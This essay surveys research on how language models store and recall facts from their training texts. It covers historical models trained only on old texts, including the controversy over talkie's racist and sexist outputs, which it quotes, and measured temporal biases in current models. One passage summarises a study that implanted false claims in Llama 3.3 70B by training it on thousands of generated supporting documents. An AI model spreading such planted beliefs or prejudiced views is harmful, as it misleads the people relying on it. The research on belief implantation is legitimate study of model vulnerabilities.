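In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how a model's accuracy on a question varies with the number of relevant training documents. For each of thousands of quiz questions, they counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer, for example Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of questions correctly with around ten such documents and more than 55% with around 10,000. The counts are rough, since only about 60% of a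 sample of the matched documents were relevant.

To test whether models do badly on rare facts only because those questions are harder, the team deleted every document matched to a sample of questions, about 30% of the corpus, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model was much less accurate than the first on questions that originally had many matching documents. Accuracy hardly changed on questions that originally had few, which both models answered badly. The number of documents therefore affected accuracy. Collecting a different corpus would not have helped much, because corpora collected independently have much the same gaps. When the team ranked the questions by number of matching documents in each of five corpora, the rankings had correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

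Models learn rare facts poorly because knowing them reduces the total training loss very little. Suppose that knowing a certain person's birthplace reduces a model's loss by 7 bits whenever a text mentions it, which happens once in a billion tokens. A minor regularity of English that reduces the loss by only 0.01 bits, but applies once in every thousand tokens, reduces it by 10,000 bits over the same billion tokens. A model without room for both reaches a lower loss by learning the regularity.

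Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, compare this to packing a knapsack and found that it produces abrupt thresholds. They mixed biographies of invented people into ordinary web text. A model with 410 million weights memorized almost none of the biographies when they made up 30% or less of the training text, but about 80% of them when they made up 40%. Longer training barely helped. When the share was 20%, a smaller model saw each biography about 3,000 times and its accuracy was still near zero. One effective remedy was to discard some biographies at random so that the rest appeared more often.

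The threshold falls as models grow, and large models can store many facts. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) estimated from controlled experiments that a model can store about 2 bits of knowledge per weight. By their estimate, that would let a model with 7 billion weights store more than the contents of the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. However, *LMEnt* (2025), which followed a model through its training, found that the model kept both learning and forgetting facts until the end.

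### Wordings

A model can memorize a sentence and still be unable to answer a question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models*, showed this with biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained models on the biographies, then on questions and answers about half the people, and tested the models on questions about the other half.

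When trained on one biography per person, the models could recite the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Most of those correct answers were birth dates, which always came right after the name. A larger model also failed, even after seeing each biography 1,350 times. With five biographies per person, each with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6%.

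To find out why, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read a person's details from the model's internal activity as it processed a biography. When the model had trained on single biographies, a probe could identify the employer in only about 2% of cases before the model reached the word just before the employer's name. The model had in effect learned that someone born on 2 October 1996 in Princeton who studied communications at MIT works for Meta. When the model had trained on varied biographies, a probe could identify the employer as soon as the model had processed the person's name. A question gives only the name, so only the second kind of storage helps answer it.

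This makes the losses described in the previous section worse. A head of state appears in thousands of texts in many wordings, while a prisoner in the Havana logbooks may appear in one line with a fixed layout. Even if that line gets into the corpus and the model memorizes it, the model may be unable to use it. But Allen-Zhu and Li found that when they gave only some of the people varied biographies, answers about the others also improved considerably, so training on well-documented lives can improve how a model stores facts about other people.

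Invented biographies are lists of separate facts, and later work has used more complicated material. Lee and colleagues continued the training of existing models on 36 recent scientific papers, court opinions and medical case reports. They compared repeating a document, paraphrasing it, and explaining its content in new forms such as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of questions and answers, always with the same number of tokens. In the setting closest to ordinary training, a model with 7 billion weights scored as follows on multiple-choice questions:

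| Training text | Facts stated in the document | Conclusions that follow from it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Document repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Document and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Document, paraphrases and explanations | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Explanations only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

The explanations helped even with facts that the document stated outright, although they contained the tested phrases less often than the document did. But training on the explanations alone made the model worse at completing sentences in the exact original words. The gains are modest, but they suggest that a model benefits from commentary as well as from repetition. Lee and colleagues also explain why earlier studies disagreed about paraphrasing. It helps more when the model processes small batches of text between weight updates than when the batches are large. *Can a Language Model Learn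 Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) similarly found that models trained on varied examples of a fact could apply it and combine it with others more accurately than models trained on one repeated sentence.

### The reversal curse

The order in which a text states a fact also affects whether a model can recall it. Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 paraphrases of each that kept the same order. The model produced the right name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the right description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When it had learned facts with the name first and was then given the description, the correct name was no more probable than a random one. The researchers called this failure the reversal curse. It also seemed to affect facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's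 parent in 79% of cases, but could name the celebrity from the parent in only 33%.

A model can reverse a statement that is in its prompt, so the failure lies in what training stores. If a text gives a name and then a description, the loss contains a term for predicting the description from the name but none for the reverse. In support of this explanation, *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that on one reversal test, a model trained partly to fill in blanks scored about 80%, while Llama, trained only to predict the next token, scored 0%. More text does not remove the problem, because most facts are rare and many appear in only one order. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, therefore trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their performance on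 reversed questions.

It is less clear that such remedies give a model a single fact it can use in both directions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found signs that models trained to predict in both directions had stored the forward and reverse versions as separate entries. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports that changing the training data is enough to fix reversal failures in ordinary next-token models. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two halves of a sentence may produce a claim the original does not support, so a fair test has to use the proper inverse, such as "son of" for "mother of".

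### Stored but hard to recall

Results from 2026 suggest that Kandpal and colleagues were much too pessimistic in 2022 when they estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion weights to answer questions about rare facts well. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as encoded if the model, given the article up to where the fact appears, usually supplies it either by continuing the text or by answering a question. They count it as known only if the model usually answers each of four questions about it correctly, two in each direction.

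GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both released in 2025, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but when they answered without reasoning first, they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them. Frequency now affects recall more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth, but it directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts in the first group and only 63.3% in the second. When the models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts they could not recall directly.

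The reversal curse has also become milder. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed the article's order and 74% when it reversed that order. Reasoning reduced this gap from about 9 points to 2, and in multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store the association in both directions and merely have trouble recalling it, but the results are also compatible with the separate entries that Coda-Forno and colleagues describe. A model given "Oasis" as an option for which band first played at the Boardwalk club can check it by recalling where Oasis first played, which needs only the forward entry. Reasoning could help in the same way, by producing candidates to check.

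All of the facts came from Wikipedia, which developers value highly and other websites often repeat. A model that has stored nearly all of them may have stored very little from a digitized parish register.

### When texts disagree

Suppose that 100 texts in the corpus give the date of an event, 90 as A and 10 as B, and that nothing in the surrounding words distinguishes the two groups. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match these frequencies, so a well-trained base model outputs A 90% of the time and B 10%.

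Developers often make outputs less random by lowering a setting called the temperature, T. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, it squares them:

P(A) = 0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.81 / 0.82 ≈ 98.8%.

As the temperature approaches zero, the model always says A. A tenth of the texts disagreed, but a user may never find out.

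| Temperature | Model says A | Correct if A is true | Correct if B is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 98.8% | 98.8% | 1.2% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

If B is true and the texts are the same, the model behaves the same way and only its accuracy changes. More training on these texts would not help. A model that matches the corpus has an average loss of 0.47 bits on the date. A model that gave the true answer, B, a probability of 99% would have a loss of about 6 bits, and training would push it back towards A. The truth of B affects training only if it left other traces in the corpus, such as a dated letter that makes B easier to predict.

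The example assumes that the context gives no clue, which is often false. Suppose that eight of the ten texts that say B and two of the 90 that say A are scholarly articles. In a prompt that reads like a scholarly article, the best prediction is then B with 80% probability, while in any other prompt it is A with about 98%. The model can therefore contain the minority view but produce it only when the prompt resembles the texts in which that view is common. Post-training can change which view an assistant gives by default.

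Real models may also depart from the frequencies, sometimes in favour of the truth. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. The usual test is whether the model finds the correct solution more probable than one incorrect solution. Krestnikov shows that this test is biased. If errors can take N forms, a model that merely matches frequencies gives the correct answer 1/2 and each error 1/(2N), so it wins the comparison without preferring the truth. He instead computed

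share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(error) over all possible errors],

which is exactly 50% for a model that only matches frequencies. When the errors were random, his largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million weights, gave the correct solution a share of 59%. On the usual test it had scored 87%. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the share was 48.8%, or 49.3% for solutions of equal length, which is essentially no preference. In larger models, with up to about 3 billion weights, making the choice of error predictable moved the correct share from 5 points above the neutral mark to 7 below it.

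Krestnikov expected the preference to arise because random errors are harder to compress than a correct rule, but two experiments designed to confirm this failed to do so, and the mechanism is unknown. The results still give little reason to expect a model to correct a claim like the date of Shakespeare's birthday. A model can learn a rule for multiplication from thousands of other problems, but no rule gives Shakespeare's birthday, and the texts that give 23 April all repeat one claim instead of varying as random errors would.

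*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) examined facts on which there are two verified accounts. It used a web corpus to estimate how often each account appears in training data, which developers rarely disclose. Exposure to the more common account mainly predicted whether a model recalled the fact at all, while exposure to the less common one predicted whether it recalled both accounts. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure to the less common account went with a rise of about 15 percentage points in recall of both. Even on a well-documented subject, a minority account therefore needs a substantial presence of its own in the training data for a model to recall it alongside the more common one.

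### Whether models learn to prefer reliable sources

A historian with the hundred texts would ask who wrote them. A model could in principle learn to do something similar, since text from a reliable source helps to predict other texts. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* by replacing the names of famous people with random aliases. The training text included definitions of the aliases, for example that "xyz" meant Cleopatra, and questions and answers about them. Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers, and those with the second never did.

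In a second stage, the model read definitions of new aliases, without any questions or answers. It later answered questions about an alias better if its definition had carried the reliable tag. Nothing in the second stage favoured that tag, so the first stage must have changed how the model learned. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets such results as inferences about which source is reliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest a more mechanical cause, which is that the first stage changed the weights so that learning a reliable definition and learning to answer questions about it require similar adjustments.

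The reported differences were small but significant, and all the data were artificial. The effect disappeared for most other word orders and weakened as batch size increased. The researchers could not explain why, in one test, definitions with a completely new tag worked better than those with the reliable tag.

Researchers working with more realistic text have put each document's web address at its beginning. Allen-Zhu and Li found in 2024 that adding domain names such as wikipedia.org greatly increased how much knowledge a model stored from a mixture of useful and useless text. They concluded that models can identify and prioritize domains rich in knowledge. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion without them.

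This could mean that the model had learned which sites are reliable, but *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) offers a second explanation, that addresses only help a model sort its training text into groups. In its experiments, topic labels worked about as well as addresses, although a document's topic does not indicate its reliability. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that detailed quality scores sped up training as much as addresses did, but coarse scores did not, and that combining scores with addresses brought no further gain. Neither explanation has been ruled out, and a domain that contains many facts is not necessarily accurate.

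The most direct test on a large model found that the sources cited in training documents had almost no effect on whether the model adopted a claim. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on up to 40,000 generated documents that supported a false claim, for example that cakes should bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all, and the model adopted the claim equally well in each case. Replacing technical language with plain language made the training somewhat less effective, but consistency between documents and direct statements of the claim mattered more. A few thousand documents were usually enough for plausible claims, and the model then defended them in debate. Claims that contradicted basic science, such as a different law of gravity, took more documents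 and were easier to dislodge.

The new documents in that experiment all agreed with one another, so it did not test whether the model would favor a good source over a bad one. *Formality is Favored* (2024) introduced conflicts between documents and found that models tended to learn the version in newspapers and scientific reports. It proposes that models come to prefer the kinds of text that most often agree with the rest of their training data. If so, the preference is useful when most texts are right but harmful otherwise. A model might learn to discount a journal that regularly corrected popular errors, because the journal would disagree with other texts more often than a website that repeated those errors.

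Models are better at ranking sources than at acting on the ranking. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that when documents in a prompt conflict, models tend to follow the one with the more credible source, though repeating a claim can also sway them. *The SMeL Test* (2025) told models to ignore an unreliable source when writing a summary, and none did so consistently. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models four-option multiple-choice questions, along with the answer of a predictor described as correct 25% of the time. Both models shifted substantially towards that answer, although 25% is no better than chance. They did so even when the stated accuracy was 0%, which should have made them avoid it.

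Such failures can arise because a model misjudges a source, or because it judges the source correctly but does not use that judgement. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) takes this distinction from an earlier benchmark. The origin of the judgements is also uncertain. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) counted how often news outlets' names appeared with the phrase "journalistic standards" in several public corpora, and the counts did not match the models' preferences.

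### What the weights retain about origin

A source can influence what a model learns without the model storing which source it was. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained probes to tell from a model's internal activity which tag had introduced an alias. When the tag came before the alias, as in the standard word order, the probes did no better than guessing, although this was the order in which the model had learned more from the reliable source. When the alias came first, the probes succeeded. The likely reason is that the model then has to predict the tag from the alias, so storing the connection reduces its training loss. When the tag comes first, the model doesn't have to predict it from the alias.

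Some information about a fact's history survives training. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, trained a small model on six similar sets of facts, one after another. Probes could distinguish early facts from late ones with about 90% accuracy, and after extra training the model could correctly report the stage at which it had learned about an entity about 80% of the time. But developers usually shuffle their corpora, so knowing when a model was trained on a sentence about Shakespeare would reveal little about who wrote that sentence.

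A model can also learn about sources from texts that name them. If many pages state that the date of Shakespeare's baptism comes from the register of Holy Trinity Church, a model can store that statement in the same way as the date. It can then name the register correctly even if it learned the date from a quiz site, because it predicts the citation separately rather than recalling where it learned the date. Identifying the texts a model learned a fact from requires separate attribution methods or training designed to preserve sources.

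## What models trained only on old texts reveal about the archive

The archive's influence on a commercial chatbot is hard to isolate because developers rarely disclose the training corpus, and because post-training changes how the model answers. A historical language model, also called a vintage model, learns only from texts written before a chosen date. Researchers can compare it with a modern model of the same design and sometimes trace an odd answer to a particular volume.

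Historians also want such models because a modern model that imitates a Victorian has learned from texts about later events. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) found that giving a modern model examples of period prose did not make its output match the period's style. Further training on old texts produced imitations that fooled an automated judge, but human readers could still tell them from genuine period prose. The paper tentatively concluded that a model may have to be trained on period prose from the start.

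### Talkie and its modern twin

Talkie, released in April 2026, was then the largest historical model its makers knew of. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. The cutoff was the public-domain boundary in American copyright law. The team kept to English because checking the data requires close familiarity with the documents, and its members are native English speakers.

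They also trained a twin with the same architecture and the same amount of computation on FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. Any large difference between the two models should therefore come from the texts. The twins performed similarly on core language understanding and numeracy, but talkie did worse on tests of knowledge. Many of the knowledge questions concerned things nobody could have known in 1930, and removing them roughly halved the gap.

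The date alone does not explain the remaining half, so that half is more informative about the archive. Levine and colleagues suspect that it comes from poor transcription and a different mix of subjects. In a separate experiment, they found that models trained on conventional OCR text learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same works. In the raw text of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, for example, stray symbols break up the words "emerald green". Simple automatic cleaning of the OCR text raised the models' relative efficiency to 68%.

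The twin experiment cannot show how much each cause contributes to the remaining gap, because the two corpora differ in subject, genre and transcription. The questions also favour the modern twin, because people today wrote them about things they find worth asking. This is Trouillot's fourth kind of silence, retrospective significance. Removing questions about modern subjects such as television does not correct this bias, because it adds none about older subjects such as harness-making.

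A test's wording can affect scores as well as its subject. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) adapted a test in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. They kept the scenes that were not tied to modern life and had an AI model rewrite some of them in older prose, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". After the rewriting, the score of the modern model Qwen3-4B fell from 66% to 54%, while that of the team's historical model rose from 36% to 40%. Talkie's score barely changed, so unfamiliar wording probably explains little of its deficit on that kind of test.

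### Different archives, different models

Göttlich, Voth and their colleagues in Zurich built Ranke-4B, a family of models with about 4 billion weights each, trained on 80 billion tokens, with cutoff dates from 1913 to 1946. They named it after Leopold von Ranke, the nineteenth-century historian who wanted to show the past as it actually was. Both the initial training and the fine-tuning use only texts from before each model's cutoff. A researcher can put the same question to several of the models and see whether the answer changes as later texts enter the corpus.

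Luo and colleagues built TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights, and trained it on a corpus of 54 billion tokens dated 1700 to 1913. The Harvard books described earlier make up 97.7% of the corpus, and the rest includes parliamentary debates, scientific papers and trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Of the Harvard volumes, the team kept only those with OCR scores above 92, which is higher than the collection's average. What TypewriterLM learned about the world before 1914, which the team describes as "one possible 1913 worldview", therefore depends heavily on which books one American university library acquired and which of those scanned well.

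An access rule can shape a training corpus as much as a library's buying policy. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish texts from up to 1918. The corpus contains no newspapers or magazines from the digital library Polona, which holds them, because its server refused the team's request for their text. Anyone who used these models to study nineteenth-century Polish opinion would be missing a large part of the periodical press because of a modern access restriction.

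For *TIMECAPSULE*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a smaller model on mostly British texts from 1800 to 1875. Parliamentary and legal documents make up 37% of the items in their corpus. The corpus contains 218 million masculine pronouns and 43.7 million feminine ones, a ratio of about five to one, although the society had roughly equal numbers of men and women.

Luo and colleagues tested several of these models on events from Wikipedia's timelines. Their strict criterion required an answer to give the correct year and at least one correct detail not in the question. The last column includes only events before each model's cutoff.

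| Model | Weights | Training corpus | Cutoff | Events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, chat version | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 1930 | 34.5% |
| Talkie, base model | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 1930 | 2.9% |
| TypewriterLM, best version | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 | 6.2% |
| TimeCapsule | 1.2 billion | 16 billion words | 1875 | 0% |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | 1913 to 1946 | not tested |

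These scores understate what the models have stored. Talkie's chat version recalled twelve times as many events as the base model it was made from, most likely because post-training taught it to answer questions. The test also measures only how well old texts cover events that Wikipedia's editors included and that a modern model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, could date correctly.

### Later facts in old corpora

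Later knowledge can enter a collection of old texts through a wrong catalogue date or a modern footnote. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930* gives the example of a 1925 book with a new preface from 1960. Levine and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize anachronistic phrases and discarded the documents it flagged. Even so, an earlier version of talkie with 7 billion weights named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws. The 13-billion-weight version can produce some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

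Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to probable sources. The model has a cutoff of 1913, but it generated a statement that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918. The probable source is *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a serial that began in 1882. An earlier version of the model generated a description of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789. For serials, the main date in the Harvard catalogue can be the year the series started, so volumes printed decades later passed the filter.

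Measured leakage is low. No model recalled more than 0.1% of the events after its cutoff on the strict criterion, or more than 0.9% on a looser one that did not require the year. But a model that recalls few events of any kind will also recall few leaked ones. TypewriterLM's best version recalled about one of 1,168 later events on the strict criterion. If it recalls leaked events at the same 6.2% rate as earlier ones, its corpus probably covers about 16 later events. The true number could well be higher, since a leaked event is likely to appear in fewer texts than an event from the model's own period.

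### What year is it?

A cutoff sets the latest possible date of a training text, but the model does not necessarily answer as if it were that year. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen describes testing talkie before its release. He asked 100 separate instances "what year is it?", and the median answer was around 1860, seventy years before the cutoff. When he asked who was president of the United States, the answer could be Herbert Hoover, who held office in 1930, or James Buchanan, with Abraham Lincoln expected to succeed him, which fits only the months around the election of 1860.

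Breen also asked 70 instances about their profession, age and place of residence. The answers overwhelmingly described men and surprisingly often placed them in London. The professions included physician, journalist, gentleman and compositor (typesetter). Farm labourers and domestic servants vastly outnumbered physicians and journalists in Victorian Britain, but they published much less.

One likely cause of these answers is that talkie's training texts span a long period. A book printed in 1925 may discuss 1860 at length and never mention 1925. The team has not released the corpus, so outsiders cannot check how much this explains. *Introducing talkie* (Willison, 2026) quotes Levine promising to try to share the data, or at least scripts to reproduce it.

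Post-training is the other likely cause. Levine and colleagues turned the base model into a conversation partner without using modern chat transcripts. Instead, they made questions and answers from old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. One of them was *Beadle's Dime Book of Practical Etiquette*, from 1859. Breen thinks the base model handles the 1920s well, and that the manuals made the chat version talk more like someone in a late Victorian parlour.

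Modern AI also shaped the chat version of talkie. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated talkie's answers during training, and the average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. The team then trained talkie on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6. They admit that this made its behaviour anachronistic. After this training, the 7-billion-weight version wrote in listicles, the numbered lists common on websites.

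The male personas probably come in large part from the corpus, since TimeCapsule's training texts show a similar imbalance. The politeness and the habit of answering questions come largely from post-training. The median year could come from either, and Breen reports no matching probe of the base model. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, reports an average dating error of 12.6 years for talkie's chat version and 30.2 years for its base model, so post-training does not simply move talkie away from the right period.

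A cleaner experiment would give the same base model several kinds of post-training. Breen suggests using the Old Bailey's records, so that the conversational habits would come from accused criminals and witnesses instead of etiquette writers. Any trait that appeared in every version would probably come from the pretraining corpus.

Luo and colleagues have done something like this on a small scale. They post-trained one version of TypewriterLM on 1,030 carefully chosen examples and another on 287,860. To keep out modern language, they limited each answer to words from a pre-cutoff source passage and common function words such as "the" and "this". The version trained on more examples scored 6.2% on the strict test, compared with 3.6% for the other. On the looser test, the two were almost equal, at 20.3% and 20.5%. The choice of post-training thus affected how often the model gave the right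 year, but hardly affected how often it had something correct to add.

### From texts to populations

Poibeau (2026), in *What Do Historical Language Models Model?*, argues that these models represent the structure of surviving texts, not past minds or populations. That structure depends on who could write, which genres people published and what later generations kept. He proposes a validity ladder that rises from textual claims to discursive claims to population-level claims. A model may support a claim on one rung without supporting any on the next.

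A textual claim is about the language of the surviving documents. When given Polish text with the old ending *-cya*, the largest *Wieszcz-XIX* model switched to the modern *-cja* in 3% of the counted words, compared with 44.5% and 77.3% for two modern Polish models. This is good evidence that the model learned the older spelling, and anyone with the texts can check it by counting. *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (Fittschen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses models trained on separate periods to find changes in how people used words. TypewriterLM defines a coach as a horse-drawn vehicle but a train as a body of cars behind a locomotive, so it has learned senses from different stages of industrialization.

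Discursive claims are about how writers of a period connected ideas and argued about them. Grigorian and Yaghoobian report that the association between "time" and "factory" is 2.1 times as strong in TimeCapsule as in a modern model, and they take this as proof of how industry changed the experience of time. The figure is fair evidence that TimeCapsule's training texts linked the two words. But Parliament spent years debating factory working hours, and parliamentary and legal documents are the largest category in the corpus. The association may reflect the habits of legislators more than those of Victorian writers in general.

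One population-level claim is that most Americans in 1930 disapproved of married women taking paid jobs. Yakura and colleagues gave talkie an unfinished sentence adapted from a 1936 Gallup poll question about paid work for wives whose husbands could support them. They acknowledge that talkie's completion cannot establish what people believed. The poll can come much closer because Gallup also asked people who never published anything, but no such poll exists for 1860.

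The selection weights explain why a bigger or better model would not remove the difficulty. Suppose that 30% of a population holds a certain view, and that the people who hold it are eight times as likely as the others to leave a text in the corpus. The view's share of the relevant texts is then

(0.3 × 8) / (0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 77%.

A base model that matched the corpus perfectly would express a minority view about three-quarters of the time.

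Other researchers hope to use historical models to study how people in the past thought. According to Yakura and colleagues, Varnum and his co-authors have proposed using these models as simulated participants in psychological studies, to approximate the responses of people who are no longer available. The PRAIRIE Institute's *Call for PhD* describes populations of "virtual ancestors". Göttlich and colleagues hope to reconstruct "thought worlds" and to extend measures of attitudes to periods before surveys existed. They point out that a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement cannot forget the war that followed, and that a modern model has the same limitation.

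A strict training cutoff is the best known way to keep hindsight out of a model, but it can't supply earlier texts that nobody wrote or kept. A model trained on nothing written after 1938 may still express only the views of people who got into print.

The hopes are more plausible for changes in attitudes than for their levels. Let o be the odds of a view in the population, the number of people who hold it divided by the number who don't, and let r be the ratio of the two groups' selection weights. The odds in the corpus are then o × r. If r stays the same between two dates, the odds in the corpus change by the same factor as the odds in the population, even though both levels are wrong. Comparing the models in a family such as Ranke-4B could in principle reveal such a change. However, it is doubtful that r stayed constant while literacy spread, newspapers multiplied and wartime governments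 censored them. Each later model is also trained on the earlier texts, which would make a rapid change look slower than it was.

### The dispute over talkie's prejudices

Talkie can produce openly bigoted answers. *The Archive is Not a Toy*, by the Canadian doctoral students Polay, Farr and Jack, includes its reply when asked whether it would let a black professor teach its child. Talkie said it would not, and added that black and white people should be kept apart. The paper also quotes an output that calls women intellectually inferior to men.

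Polay and colleagues blame the choice of texts. They argue that the team used easily obtained printed English, most of it probably by white, male and elite writers, and left out handwritten and multilingual sources. Farr had asked Levine and Radford about such gaps five months before the release, and she reports that they considered the questions outside their present scope. The critics also object to presenting talkie as "an LM from 1930", because a casual user has no reason to think its answers reflect the opinions of a narrow group.

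The makers warn in their release note that talkie reflects the culture and values of its texts and can produce offensive outputs. According to the critics, the team described post-training against such outputs as putting a thumb on the scale. Duvenaud said on the podcast *Hard Fork* that the team chose the corpus because it wanted to make everything publicly available and the 1930s offered "almost zero legal headaches". After the release, the team added a second model that hides flagged messages behind a button labelled "Show it anyway".

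Grigorian and Yaghoobian make a stronger case against guardrails, arguing that a model trained to refuse racist or imperialist text is useless for studying racism and empire, and that correcting its prejudices would falsify the historical record. Luo and colleagues still plan to include safety warnings and guardrails in future public releases of their models.

Grigorian and Yaghoobian are largely right when the purpose is research on the texts. Suppressing talkie's answer about the professor would not add a single text by a Black teacher of the 1920s, and it would hide a real feature of the corpus. But the argument against interfering with the model's output does not apply to the chat version, because the team had already shaped it with etiquette manuals and Claude's ratings. Researchers can download the models without the filter, so a more careful public chatbot would barely affect their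 work. The critics suggest warning users that the content is probably incomplete and at best a narrow perspective on the past, which would be more informative than "potentially inappropriate". However, their statement that such prejudices belonged largely to the white elite is itself a claim about a whole population, and it needs outside evidence as much as talkie's answers do.

Users draw conclusions about whole populations from talkie. Yakura and colleagues randomly assigned 240 people to talk with either talkie or GPT-5.5 and predict its moral judgements. Before and after, participants rated how much people of about 100 years ago valued being kind, honest and good, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average fell from 5.49 to 4.66 in the talkie group and only from 5.54 to 5.39 in the other. The researchers count this as a success because it counters people's tendency to believe, without good evidence,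 that morals have declined. But participants lowered their opinion of a whole generation after about 22 minutes with a model trained on its printed texts. For the prediction task, the researchers also favoured the verdict talkie gave most often, so participants saw less of the disagreement preserved in the archive.

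## How current models misjudge earlier periods and poorly recorded peoples

Commercial models learn from far more text than talkie did, including what historians have written since 1930, and they answer most factual questions about the past much better. But most of that text is recent, and some peoples and places barely appear in it. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured the resulting errors by comparing models' answers with an outside standard, such as experts' ratings of old weather reports or a country's official statistics.

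### Five centuries of weather

Climate historians convert old descriptions of the weather into the Pfister index, which rates a month from −3 (very cold) to +3 (very warm) relative to a local historical baseline. In *Who Warmed the Archives?*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) asked six models to rate 702 passages from chronicles, diaries and newspapers, mostly in German and dated 1500 to 2000. They defined a model's bias as its rating minus the experts' rating. When they fitted a straight line to the bias against the year of the passage, it sloped upward for all six models.

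| Model | Rise in bias per century | Same, with dates removed | Average bias, 1500–1599 | Average bias, 1850–1899 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.344 | 0.354 | −0.328 | +0.600 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.272 | 0.269 | −0.525 | +0.500 |
| Kimi-K2.6-Fast | 0.257 | not tested | −0.550 | +0.200 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 0.250 | 0.303 | −0.483 | +0.258 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.201 | not tested | −0.300 | +0.333 |
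| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.129 | 0.124 | −0.683 | −0.008 |

The models rated the sixteenth century too cold, although the paper's subtitle says that they overestimate historical warmth. Most of them rated the late nineteenth century too warm. A historian who relied on these ratings would therefore find a warming trend that the experts' ratings do not show. At Gemini's rate, the trend would be about 1.4 points over four centuries.

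The year of the passage explains only 1% to 5% of the variation in bias, so most of the error has other causes. Gemini rated a report of an ice jam in January 1942 at +2.5, although the index for that month was −3. The trend still matters for comparisons between centuries, because averaging thousands of passages from each century would cancel most of the scattered errors but not the trend.

The sample is balanced only for the years before 1900. For those years, Creanga and Dinu drew 300 new passages, with equal numbers from cold, neutral and warm months in each of five periods. For the twentieth century, they saved money by reusing 402 unbalanced passages from an earlier test. This could distort the trend, because a model whose ratings stay near the middle of the scale will seem too warm on a set with many cold months. But uneven sampling cannot explain the whole effect, because every model's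 bias rises by 0.6 to 1.0 points between the last two columns of the table, which come entirely from the balanced part of the sample.

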